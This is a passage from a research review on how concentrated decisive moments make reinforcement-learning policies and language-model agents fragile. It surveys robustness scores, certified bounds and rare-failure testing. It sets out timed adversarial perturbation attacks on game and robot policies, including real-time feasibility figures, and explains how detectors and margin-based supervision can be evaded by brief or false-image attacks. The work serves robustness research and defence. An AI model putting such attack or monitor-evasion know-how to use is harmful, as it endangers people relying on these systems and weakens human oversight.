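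Even if all the policies failed in the same states, the cause could be a weakness they share rather than the task. A second experiment would therefore let an expert take over after the error. It would measure the return with and without the wrong action, both when the policy stays in control and when the expert takes over. Putting these four returns into the formula for how much an error lowers the return gives the task's share and the policy's share, to the extent that the expert plays nearly perfectly.

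In TORCS, for example, a strong driving program could take over one step after each fatal wrong turn on Sun and colleagues' map. If it avoided a crash, the task had not made that crash inevitable. None of the attack experiments described so far included such a takeover. Lan and colleagues' test is the closest, but there the agent took over from another competent agent in a good state.

The remaining experiment would compare how often perturbations succeed in decisive and in ordinary states. For each state, the experimenter would find the smallest perturbation that causes the action with the largest loss of return, then compare the perturbation's size with that loss. Equal sizes in both kinds of state would confirm the premise of the argument that the concentration comes from the task. Smaller perturbations in decisive states would mean that the network adds to the concentration.

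*CROP* did something similar for Pong, but it used guaranteed limits instead of successful attacks and did not measure the harm errors cause. Fan and colleagues compared false observations with forced actions, but only at moments their attackers chose. Pong would be the easiest setting for the full experiment, because a saved game can be replayed from any step and a program that tracks the ball could serve as the expert. A walking robot would probably be more informative, because policies differ most there in how well they recover.

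## What do average robustness scores miss?

An average robustness score can rank two policies in the wrong order. On the 100-step route with three junctions, a wrong turn at a junction loses the whole reward of 1, and a wrong action at any other step loses 0.001. Suppose an attacker can mislead policy A only at the junctions and policy B only at the other 97 steps. An attack on every step changes A's action 3 percent of the time and B's 97 percent of the time. A therefore scores as far more robust, but its return under that attack is 0, while B's is about 0.90.

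### What the common scores count

The share of changed actions misleads here because it counts every step equally. Weighting each step by its error cost fixes this. Let c_t be the cost of the worst wrong action at step t, and let x_t be 1 if a perturbation changes the action there and 0 otherwise. Then

weighted share = Σ c_t x_t / Σ c_t

This is 97 percent for A and 3 percent for B.

Guarantees for single steps have the same weakness. *CROP* reports a certified ratio, the share of steps at which no perturbation below a given size can change the action. This ratio could be as high as 97 percent for A but no higher than 3 percent for B. In Pong, though, the guarantees were strongest as the ball approached the paddle, so a weighted ratio would probably be higher than the plain one.

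Even a certified ratio of 97 percent guarantees nothing about the return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a single step without a guarantee can make the resulting bound on the return uninformative or impractical to compute. *CROP* computes such a bound by following every sequence of actions that the permitted perturbations could cause and taking the lowest return. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences grows quickly. Two possible actions at each of B's 97 weak steps give about 10²⁹ sequences, although the search can merge the many that lead to the same state. In Pong, the method guaranteed a return above zero only for small perturbations.

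Another common score is the mean return under random disturbances. If the agent makes a random error at 1 percent of the steps on the junction route, it gets through all three junctions with probability 0.99³, or 97 percent, and its mean return is about 0.97. An agent that lost 3 percent of its reward in every episode would have the same mean, but here nearly all the loss comes from the 3 percent of episodes that return nothing. The median return is 0.999, which doesn't reflect these episodes at all. *CROP* lists resistance to outliers as one advantage of its bound on the median, but the outliers on this route are the failed episodes.

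The mean return when an attacker perturbs every step ranks A and B correctly, but it doesn't show how few of those perturbations were necessary. Policy C drives a different route of 100 steps, where each wrong action lowers the return by 0.01 and the attacker can mislead the policy at any step. Like A's, its return falls to 0 when the attacker perturbs every step, but a single perturbation lowers it by only 0.01.

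Current benchmarks mostly vary the size of perturbations rather than their number. *RoAd-RL* (2026) tests driving agents at five perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05 and divides the area under the curve of returns by the undisturbed baseline. If straight lines connect the results at the tested sizes, a policy that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and loses all of it at 0.05 scores 0.75. A policy whose return falls steadily to half at 0.05 gets the same score.

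*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the undisturbed return, the return under each of three kinds of learned attack, and the lowest of those three. The minimum is a good safeguard against an attack that happens to be weak, but it doesn't show whether the damage took a few steps or hundreds.

### Return against budget

A curve showing R(k), the lowest expected return that an attacker can cause by perturbing at most k steps, is more informative than an average score. A second curve can show the mean return when the attacker perturbs k steps at random times. The gap between the curves shows how much damage comes from timing.

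| Return when the attacker perturbs | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the worst step | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| one random step | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| the worst 5 steps | 0 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 5 random steps | 0.86 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| every step | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Only A has a gap between well-timed and random perturbations. The gap shrinks as the budget grows, as it does with forced errors on this route.

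For a small task with a known model, R(k) can come from the same kind of backward calculation that Mannor and colleagues used for planning, with the policy held fixed. Let W_t(s, k) be the lowest expected return from state s at step t when the attacker has k perturbations left. Then

W_t(s, k) = min { q_t(s, π(s), k), min over a in A(s, ε) of q_t(s, a, k − 1) }

where q_t(s, a, j) is the reward for action a plus the average of W_{t+1} in the next state with j perturbations left. As before, A(s, ε) is the set of actions that a permitted perturbation can bring about. With k = 0, only the first term remains. R(k) is the value in the starting state.

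In a larger task, researchers have to search for a good attack. The attack they find gives only an upper limit on R(k), because a better one may exist. A mathematical guarantee gives a lower limit, so the true curve lies between the two.

A single number can summarise how uneven the costs are:

concentration = (Σ of c_t over the costliest 5 percent of steps) / (Σ of c_t over all steps)

If c_t counts only wrong actions that the attacker can cause, the concentration is 100 percent for A and about 5 percent for B and C. The concentration should be read alongside the sum of c_t, because a policy whose only weak step has a c_t of 0.001 would also reach 100 percent. It also excludes failures that take two errors in a row, but the curve shows them. In the version of the route where a junction goes wrong only after two errors, R(1) is 0.999 and R(2) is 0.

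A tail average, the mean return over the worst few percent of episodes, is useful for accidental errors. With random errors at 1 percent of the steps, the junction route has a mean return of 0.97 over all episodes, about 0.4 over the worst 5 percent, and 0 over the worst 1 percent. On C's route the mean is 0.99, and even the worst 1 percent of episodes return about 0.95. The tail average separates two routes whose ordinary averages are nearly equal. But it doesn't show which steps caused the failures, and if only one episode in 10,000 fails, even the average over the worst 1 percent will be high.

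### Guarantees for a total budget

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the return against an attacker who may divide a budget among the steps in any way. The attacker can wait for the decisive moment and can react to everything that has happened so far. The budget B limits the total size of the perturbations:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

where ‖δ_t‖ is the Euclidean size of the change at step t. If the attacker changes k steps by at most ε each, the total is at most ε√k. A guarantee for B therefore covers any number of steps up to (B/ε)², or nine steps if B is three times ε.

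To obtain the guarantee, the agent adds random noise of strength σ to every observation before choosing an action. The researchers then play many episodes without an attacker and measure how often the agent reaches a given return. If it does so with probability p, then under any attack within the budget it still does so with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an agent that succeeds in 97 percent of its noisy episodes, the guaranteed success rate is 81 percent when B equals σ, 45 percent when B is 2σ, and 13 percent when B is 3σ. The attacker may change some of the agent's actions without voiding the guarantee, because it applies directly to the return.

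Timing drops out of the formula because the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every step, so only the total size of the perturbations determines how hard they are to distinguish from the noise. The proof shows that the worst attacker can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation, in an environment where the return depends entirely on that number. The guarantee is therefore the same as it would be if every task's fragility were as concentrated as possible.

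The guarantee works well when one mistake can decide the episode. In a version of Pong that ended after one ball, and in balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed return of the noisy agents was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under attack, though this comparison also includes the benefit of the noise. In a full game of Pong to 21 points, the guarantee was useless. Each rally is nearly independent of the one before, so an attacker who needs a budget of b to win one ball needs about √21 × b, or 4.6b, to win all 21. The formula does not account for this and allows for the possibility that a single perturbation ruins the whole game.

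A bound in *CROP* has almost the same form, with ε√T in place of B, because it allows a perturbation of size ε at each of T steps. A perturbation of 0.1 at each of 100 steps corresponds to a total budget of 1. The attacker in Kumar and colleagues' setting could use all of that budget in one step.

Later work has tightened these limits. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained higher guaranteed returns at large budgets, especially in the Atari game Freeway, though the advantage shrank as the noise grew stronger. For the cart-pole task, it also gives a guarantee against an attacker who can change a limited number of actions. This guarantee is a lower limit on R(k) for forced actions, and of these guarantees it comes closest to showing how many wrong steps a policy can survive.

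In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead of the proof. They note that the guaranteed return falls rapidly to zero as the budget grows, and that for a noisy agent it is well below what the same agent earns without noise. Their method trains the policy to have larger safe radii at individual steps, and achieved up to twice the guaranteed return of earlier training methods.

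These guarantees still concern the mean return or the chance of reaching a threshold. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, combine a total budget with a score that penalises bad episodes:

score = (1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0

When β is close to 0, the score is close to the mean. Lowering β below 0 gives the worst episodes more weight. For an agent that gets 1 in 97 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, the score is 0.95 at β = −1, 0.66 at β = −5 and 0.35 at β = −10. Li and colleagues found that training policies with such a penalty usually raised their guaranteed scores, particularly at large budgets, but too strong a penalty made the policies overcautious and lowered the scores again.

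### Why rare failures are expensive to measure

All these scores except the guarantees depend on failures occurring in tests. If an agent fails with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million episodes without a failure.

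Measuring the failure probability p takes even longer. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures observed, so getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a simulated robot failed in 0.036 percent of episodes, so 100 failures would take about 280,000 episodes. For language-model agents, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a failure probability of one in a billion could produce many failures if more than a billion people run agents continuously.

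Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid had to stand without falling. In the other, a car had to drive around the TORCS simulator without hitting a wall. The researchers didn't alter the observations, and they used only starting postures and tracks that could occur normally. A typical humanoid, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. Running 300,000 random test episodes would still have left a 6 or 7 percent chance of seeing no falls. When the researchers used random testing to compare 50 humanoid policies from different points in training, 36 never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36.

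To solve this, they trained a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The final agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. They then drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the median over five agents for finding a failure, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95 percent of attempts.

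| Task | Finding a failure, random tests | Finding a failure, with the predictor | Estimating the rate, random tests | Estimating the rate, with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Testing mostly dangerous cases produces too many failures, so the estimate has to correct for this. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each result by how much less often the case occurs in normal use than in the test:

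estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (p(x_i) / q(x_i)) × C_i

Here p(x) is the probability of case x in normal use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and C_i is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose an agent on the junction route makes exactly one error per episode, at a random step, so it fails 3 percent of the time. A tester instead places the error at a junction in half the tests and at an ordinary step in the other half. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, and the average is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, which matches the true failure rate. The variance per test falls from 0.0291 to 0.0009, so the tester needs about 1/32 as many episodes for the same precision.

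This approach reduces the number of tests needed only if the predictor can identify where failures are likely. If it overlooks a kind of failure, the tester will rarely try the conditions that cause it and may report a failure rate that is too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and also that their approach won't work if the final agent fails in ways that its weaker versions didn't. Their results show that failures cluster in a few starting conditions, not that they depend on a few steps within an episode, which is the kind of concentration studied in the attack experiments.

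### Testing only the dangerous moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to moments within a drive. A trained network controlled the vehicles around the car under test. These vehicles usually behaved as in recorded traffic, but occasionally one made a dangerous manoeuvre at a moment the network selected.

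Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train a network that could make the car crash more often, because crashes were so rare that almost none of the data was useful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every state in which a crash seemed impossible in the near future, for instance within a second, and joined the remaining states. This removed 99.3 percent of the steps, including every step of 80.5 percent of the episodes. Training succeeded with the remaining 0.7 percent.

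To estimate the car's crash rate, they then trained the traffic. In normal simulated traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million 400-metre drives. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent took 190 million drives, or about 30 crashes. With the trained traffic, the car crashed in 0.3 percent of drives, and after weighting, 91,000 drives were enough for the same precision.

Restricting the interference to a few moments also limits how large the weights can become, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. On the junction route, suppose a tester raises the chance of an error from 1 to 10 percent. The average squared weight is about 5,500 if the change applies at all 100 steps, but 1.3 if it applies only at the three junctions. A larger average squared weight usually means a noisier estimate, so a tester who knows which steps matter can measure failures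 with fewer episodes by changing only those steps.

However, the 0.7 percent is the share of steps at which the surrounding traffic could soon have caused a crash, according to a measure designed to overestimate that risk. It is not the share of decisive states for a learned driving policy, and the researchers didn't force errors on the car itself. Decisive states are also hard to find in general. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors tend either to raise too many alarms or to overlook dangerous events.

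Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why rarity hampers training as well as testing. A network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, how a small change in its weights would affect performance. If only a share ρ of the data is safety-critical and the rest contributes nothing on average, leaving out the rest doesn't change the expected estimate. Under a further assumption, the estimate's variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ. For the 0.7 percent of steps that Feng and colleagues kept, 1/ρ is about 140.

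A further assumption is that critical data produce no larger signals than ordinary data. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the beginning of training, when the network's weights are still random. Later, a near-collision probably produces a larger signal than an empty road, so leaving out the empty road would help less. Their preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), adds that keeping only the crashes would be a mistake. The network also has to learn from near misses, and the early part of a drive that ends in a crash may contain nothing critical.

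### When the average is the right score

If errors strike without regard to what the agent is doing, the mean return already gives decisive states the weight they deserve. Suppose an error occurs at step t with a small probability q_t and costs c_t. Then, approximately,

expected loss = Σ q_t c_t = T × (mean of q × mean of c + covariance of q and c)

When q is the same at every step, the covariance is zero, but each error at a junction still lowers the return a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. A company that runs many delivery robots and cares only about the total number of deliveries could rely on the mean return if it tests enough episodes with disturbances that resemble the real ones.

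Real disturbances often depend on the situation, and an attacker who waits for the right moment is the extreme case. If errors are three times as likely at the junctions as on average, while the overall rate stays at 1 percent, the mean return falls from 0.97 to 0.91. If every error occurs at a junction, at the same overall rate, the policy errs at each junction with probability one third and the mean return is 0.30.

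Accidents involving automated cars suggest that such a link exists on the road. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 involving human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to have an accident than human-driven ones in most comparable situations, with exceptions including turning and driving at dawn or dusk. A later review, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, describes a study in which automated cars performed poorly in low light and complex traffic during road tests.

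We can't tell from accident figures whether the cars made more errors while turning or whether each error did more harm. Both are plausible, since a turn changes the camera's view quickly and can take the car across other traffic. If both are true, the covariance between error frequency and harm per error is positive, and a test that spreads its noise evenly over the drive will underestimate the danger. The same applies to the policy's own errors, because a policy is most likely to err in situations it rarely met in training, such as near-collisions.

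Disturbances can also be independent of the situation but last for several steps, as when sunlight blinds a camera. Liu and Feng note that misidentifying an object in one image may do no harm, while misidentifying it in a series of images can be dangerous. In the version of the route where a junction goes wrong only after two errors in a row, independent errors at 1 percent of the steps cause about 0.03 percent of episodes to fail. If the same number of errors always come in pairs, about 1.5 percent of episodes fail, which is 50 times as many.

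A tester could deal with both problems by recording real disturbances and the situations in which they occurred, then replaying the disturbances at full length in similar situations. The mean return would then include the covariance and the effect of runs of errors. For failures as rare as the humanoid's falls, the tester would still need importance sampling to measure the mean return in a reasonable number of episodes.

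## What follows for agents in use?

An attacker needs three things to make a real self-driving car or robot fail by perturbing a few steps: access to what the policy observes, knowledge of the right moment, and a perturbation that is ready in time. Most experiments give the attacker the access and much of the knowledge, so they show how fragile a policy is, but not how easily someone could exploit that fragility outside a simulator. There seems to be no documented case of such an attack on an agent in use.

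### Access, timing and computing speed

In the experiments, the attacker usually writes numbers straight into the network's input. On a real machine, the attacker would have to break into the electronics between the sensor and the policy, and might then also be able to send commands to the motors and force the wrong action directly. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, similarly note that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need to compute perturbations.

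An attacker can alter the scene itself, for example with a sticker or a projected light, without breaking into the system. But the change must work from different camera angles and in changing light. It must also survive the camera's rounding to 256 brightness levels, which would erase the smallest changes that Huang and colleagues used.

The rules for choosing when to attack relied on the policy's own outputs, a model of the task, or a second agent trained over many episodes. An attacker in the field can't repeat an episode to find the best moment, but may not need to if that moment is easy to see, as when a car begins to turn left at a junction.

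Computation time is the best measured of the three conditions. Tekgul and colleagues attacked policies for three Atari games and two simulated robots, and compared each method's running time with the time available between images. The table gives both times in milliseconds.

| | Pong, DQN | Walker2d, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| New perturbation for each observation | 1.3 | 0.31 |
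| One perturbation, computed during the episode | 5,300 | 20 |
| One perturbation, computed beforehand | 0.027 | 0.029 |

Computing one perturbation during the episode is too slow, because the attacker would have to freeze the game for five seconds. The other two methods are fast enough. In the fastest, the attacker records one episode, spends five seconds to just over two minutes computing a perturbation that works on almost any image, and later only has to add it to the images. With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, such perturbations cut the DQN policy's score in Pong from 21 to about −20.

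An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each observation would also have to change stored images, because the Pong policy has already stored three of the four images in its input when the attacker begins to compute. A precomputed perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker can add it to each image as it arrives. But to alter all four images used for one decision, the attacker has to start three decisions earlier, or about 0.2 seconds.

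Choosing when to attack can also be quick. The policy takes about 0.4 milliseconds to respond in Pong, so an attacker with a copy of it could apply Lin and colleagues' preference rule to every image and still act in time. Sun and colleagues' look-ahead rule would take longer because it has to predict the outcome of each wrong action.

These timings assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the network. The attacks also changed every image, so they show that the computation is fast enough, but not that a few such perturbations would suffice. On the robots, the changes had to be much larger, around 0.2, to mislead the policy effectively. Some attacks need no such computation: Xiong and Chang's attacker only had to delay the camera images.

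Tekgul and colleagues also propose a detector that looks for sequences of actions the agent rarely takes. An attack of one or two steps would probably give it little evidence, and the agent might lose the ball before the detector raised an alarm.

### Faults that nobody planned

The environment responds only to the action, so a wrong action does the same harm whether an attacker or a dirty lens caused it. Some of the attacks resemble ordinary faults. A congested network can delay images, as Xiong and Chang's attacker did, and a bad connection can cut off a motor, as in Haroon and colleagues' experiments.

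A single ordinary fault is much less dangerous than a single attack, because an attacker can choose the moment and aim for the worst action. But in a large fleet, even rare faults will sometimes occur at decisive steps. Suppose that a sensor misreads with a probability of one in a million at each step, that a trip contains ten decisive steps, and that half of the misreadings at those steps lead to a fatal action. Then about five trips in a million fail, and a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would have about one such failure every two days.

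### When a machine can absorb one bad reading

Real machines often have protections that the attacked policies lacked, such as redundant sensors. If three sensors measure the same distance and the machine uses the middle value, one wrong sensor has little effect. This protection fails when something such as fog or low sun causes errors in all three sensors, or when an attacker changes the value after the machine has combined the readings.

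A filter can do something similar over time. Suppose the true distance is 10 metres and the machine always uses the middle value of its last three readings. One false reading of 50 has no effect, because the middle value of 10, 10 and 50 is 10. Two false readings in a row still produce two wrong values, one step late. The middle value of 10, 50 and 50 is 50, and the next value is also 50 even if the new reading is correct. Two wrong values would be enough for an attack like Sun and colleagues' two-step attack on Pong.

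Filters have drawbacks too. This one delays every real change by one step, which is too long at some decisive moments. If it were applied to each pixel in Pong, it could erase a fast ball altogether, because the ball is in any one place for only one image.

Physical inertia protects a machine because a brief wrong command has little time to move it. If wrong steering accelerates a car sideways at a constant rate a for a time t, the car ends up at²/2 off course and drifts at a speed of at. With a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared:

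| Duration of the wrong steering | Distance off course | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.4 cm | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.4 seconds | 24 cm | 1.2 m/s |

After 0.05 seconds, the policy has plenty of time to correct the error. OpenVLA-OFT, the robot policy that Wu and colleagues attacked, commits to its actions for longer than that based on one observation. A car driven this way could be in the next lane two or three seconds later if nothing corrected its course.

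Inertia is probably one reason to doubt that the single-step crash in TORCS would carry over to a real car, because a real steering motor needs time to turn the wheel as far as Sun and colleagues allowed. But inertia gives no protection when a brief command has a lasting effect, as when a gripper opens and drops a glass. It also helps little if the false reading stays in the policy's memory, or if the machine is unstable and small errors grow on their own.

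### Can people supervise only the dangerous steps?

Grushin and colleagues suggest that one team could monitor several drones or self-driving trucks by watching each only when its safety margin is small. The safety margin is the number of random actions the vehicle can probably tolerate. In Beamrider, watching the riskiest 5 percent of steps would have covered 47 percent of the A3C policy's losses and a smaller share of the APE-X policy's.

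A supervisor who had to watch 5 percent of an agent's steps could do little else. Policies in Atari games usually decide 15 times a second, which would mean an average of 45 alerts a minute, though many would come in clusters. Most would be false alarms. If the agent lost its ship once every 1,000 steps, there would be 50 alerts per loss, and even for the better-covered policy, only about one alert in 100 would come just before a loss.

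The warning also comes late. The 47 percent refers to the last step before the loss, which leaves 0.07 seconds. With a tolerance of 1.0, four steps (0.27 seconds) before a loss, the A3C policy's margin had already fallen to 3.4, compared with 9.2 on average, but the APE-X policy's margin was still 4.5, close to its average of 4.7. A person needs about 0.27 seconds to press a button when they expect the signal, and much longer to understand a traffic situation and take the wheel. An automatic response, such as slowing down when the margin is small, would suit these time scales better.

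Supervision of this kind could also fail during an attack, because the margin depends on the network's outputs, which depend on the observation. A false image can make a dangerous moment look harmless to both the supervisor and the policy. Grushin and colleagues leave this question to future work, along with testing with human supervisors and checking whether margins measured in a simulator hold in the real world. Their other proposed use, reviewing failed episodes afterwards, seems more practical for now, since an engineer can start with the steps that had the smallest margins and take as much time as necessary.

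### Where language-model agents go wrong

Agents built on large language models have more time to get help. Such an agent might fix a software bug by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each step is a command or another use of a tool. Researchers have tried to find the step at which failed runs went wrong.

An early collection, the 2025 benchmark Who&When, contains failed runs by teams of agents, with a label for the step that caused each failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare the published results with rules that don't read the run at all:

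| Part of Who&When | Accuracy in 2025 | Best accuracy by 2026 | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically built teams | 25.5 percent | 52 percent | 16 percent (always the first step) |
| Hand-built teams | 8.8 percent | 28 percent | 12 percent (always the last step) |

The labels are judgements made in hindsight, so a low score can mean that a method missed the error or that the label is wrong. *Who&When Pro* avoids this by creating the errors. Each of its 12,326 failed runs begins with an exact replay of a successful run, into which the researchers insert an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Every run therefore has a decisive step, so the collection can't show how often ordinary failures have one. Inserted errors can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in 99.7 percent of the runs of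 one agent, ALFAgent, the faulty step was the last one with any written reasoning.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, came closest to measuring error cost as researchers do in games. They took failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, restored the situation after various steps and let the agent continue many times from each. The share of successful continuations estimates V_t, the chance of success after step t. Since V_T is 0 at the end of a failed run,

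Σ (V_{t−1} − V_t) = V_0 − V_T = V_0

so the drops add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start. This is the same cancellation as in the performance difference lemma, applied to one run. If the environment is deterministic, each drop is the error cost of the action the agent actually took.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop in the chance of success makes up at least half of the sum of all the drops, and erosion otherwise. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.6, then falls by 0.4 at one step and by 0.05 at each of four others. The largest drop is 67 percent of the total, so the failure is a cliff.

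They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, and 20 and 40 with a smaller model. About a third of these failures therefore show the concentration seen in games. The sample includes only tasks that the agent solved in some attempts but not in others, because the agent has no chance of success to lose on a task it never solves.

The most damaging step usually looked harmless. It came about 28 percent of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32. Four leading language models that read the transcripts identified the most damaging step in only 7 of 188 answers. At two thirds of the labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance of success didn't fall. Their own method was also imprecise,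 finding the exact step only 28 percent of the time when they simulated it on known curves.

### Fatal for the agent, but not for the task

Naagarajan and Streif used a stricter test, in which a step counts as decisive only if the agent can no longer reach the goal, whatever it does next. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a person while the goal could still be reached.

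On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 8 percent, well below the roughly one third that Shen and colleagues classed as cliffs. The two studies used different agents and chose their runs differently, but the gap makes sense because a coding agent can usually change a file back, so a perfect player could recover from most of its mistakes. Runs fail because the agent adopts a wrong idea and keeps working from it. Most of the harm from an error is therefore the policy's share, as defined earlier. The task can matter much more elsewhere. In a benchmark of telephone and internet support, 87 percent of failures had a step that made the goal unreachable.

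### Errors that an agent notices and undoes

A language-model agent can recognise its mistake and deliberately reverse it, whereas a Pong policy that recovers from a wrong move is only responding to the paddle's current position. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents corrected 55 percent of their errors in desktop tasks and 33 percent in web tasks, typically within two or three steps, though one correction took 78. In about three quarters of the recoveries, the agent visibly recognised the error.

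How often an agent recovers from its errors depends on the model. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66 percent, though both models are now old. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19 percent of its faulty steps, on different tasks.

Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18 percent of those in which they corrected only some, and 21 percent of those in which they corrected none. One uncorrected error may be enough to make an agent fail, although agents probably also correct more errors in easier tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

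Agents therefore resemble game-playing policies in how the harm from errors adds up and in having some decisive steps, but they differ in how much time they have and how easily they can undo mistakes. A coding agent can spend many steps checking its work, whereas a policy driving a skidding car can't pause. Software can also be restored to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's history together with the state of its environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point with what it has learned, and reports higher success rates. However, a wrong idea can stay in the agent's written history and shape every later step, much as a false image can stay in a Dreamer agent's memory.

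### When to step in

If the point of no return comes some time after the costliest step, a supervisor has time to intervene. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the median gap was six steps. They estimate that restarting the agent when a fresh start was clearly more promising than continuing would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 44 to 57 percent, assuming the supervisor never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Restarting at the step a language model had labelled as the mistake would have lowered the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because two of the models also labelled mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

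A single better action can also rescue a run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) let 13 language models each replace one action in 62 failed runs of simulated office work. The original agent then continued by itself. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with replaying the original action. A good action at another step might also have rescued the run, so the replaced step was not necessarily the only decisive one.

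Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Each could step in once per run, and only before an action that the agent couldn't undo, such as a refund or an e-mail. The average run had 17 such actions. The software can recognise them from the tool the agent is about to use, so it doesn't need a noisy estimate like the safety margin in Beamrider. Models that were good at explaining failures were not necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failed runs afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

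This kind of supervision also works less well when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that uses the model's internal activity to flag unusual runs. They calculate that if 1 percent of all runs fail and the monitor's threshold is set to flag 10 percent of successful runs, only 6 percent of its alerts would be correct, or about 16 false alarms for every failure it catches.
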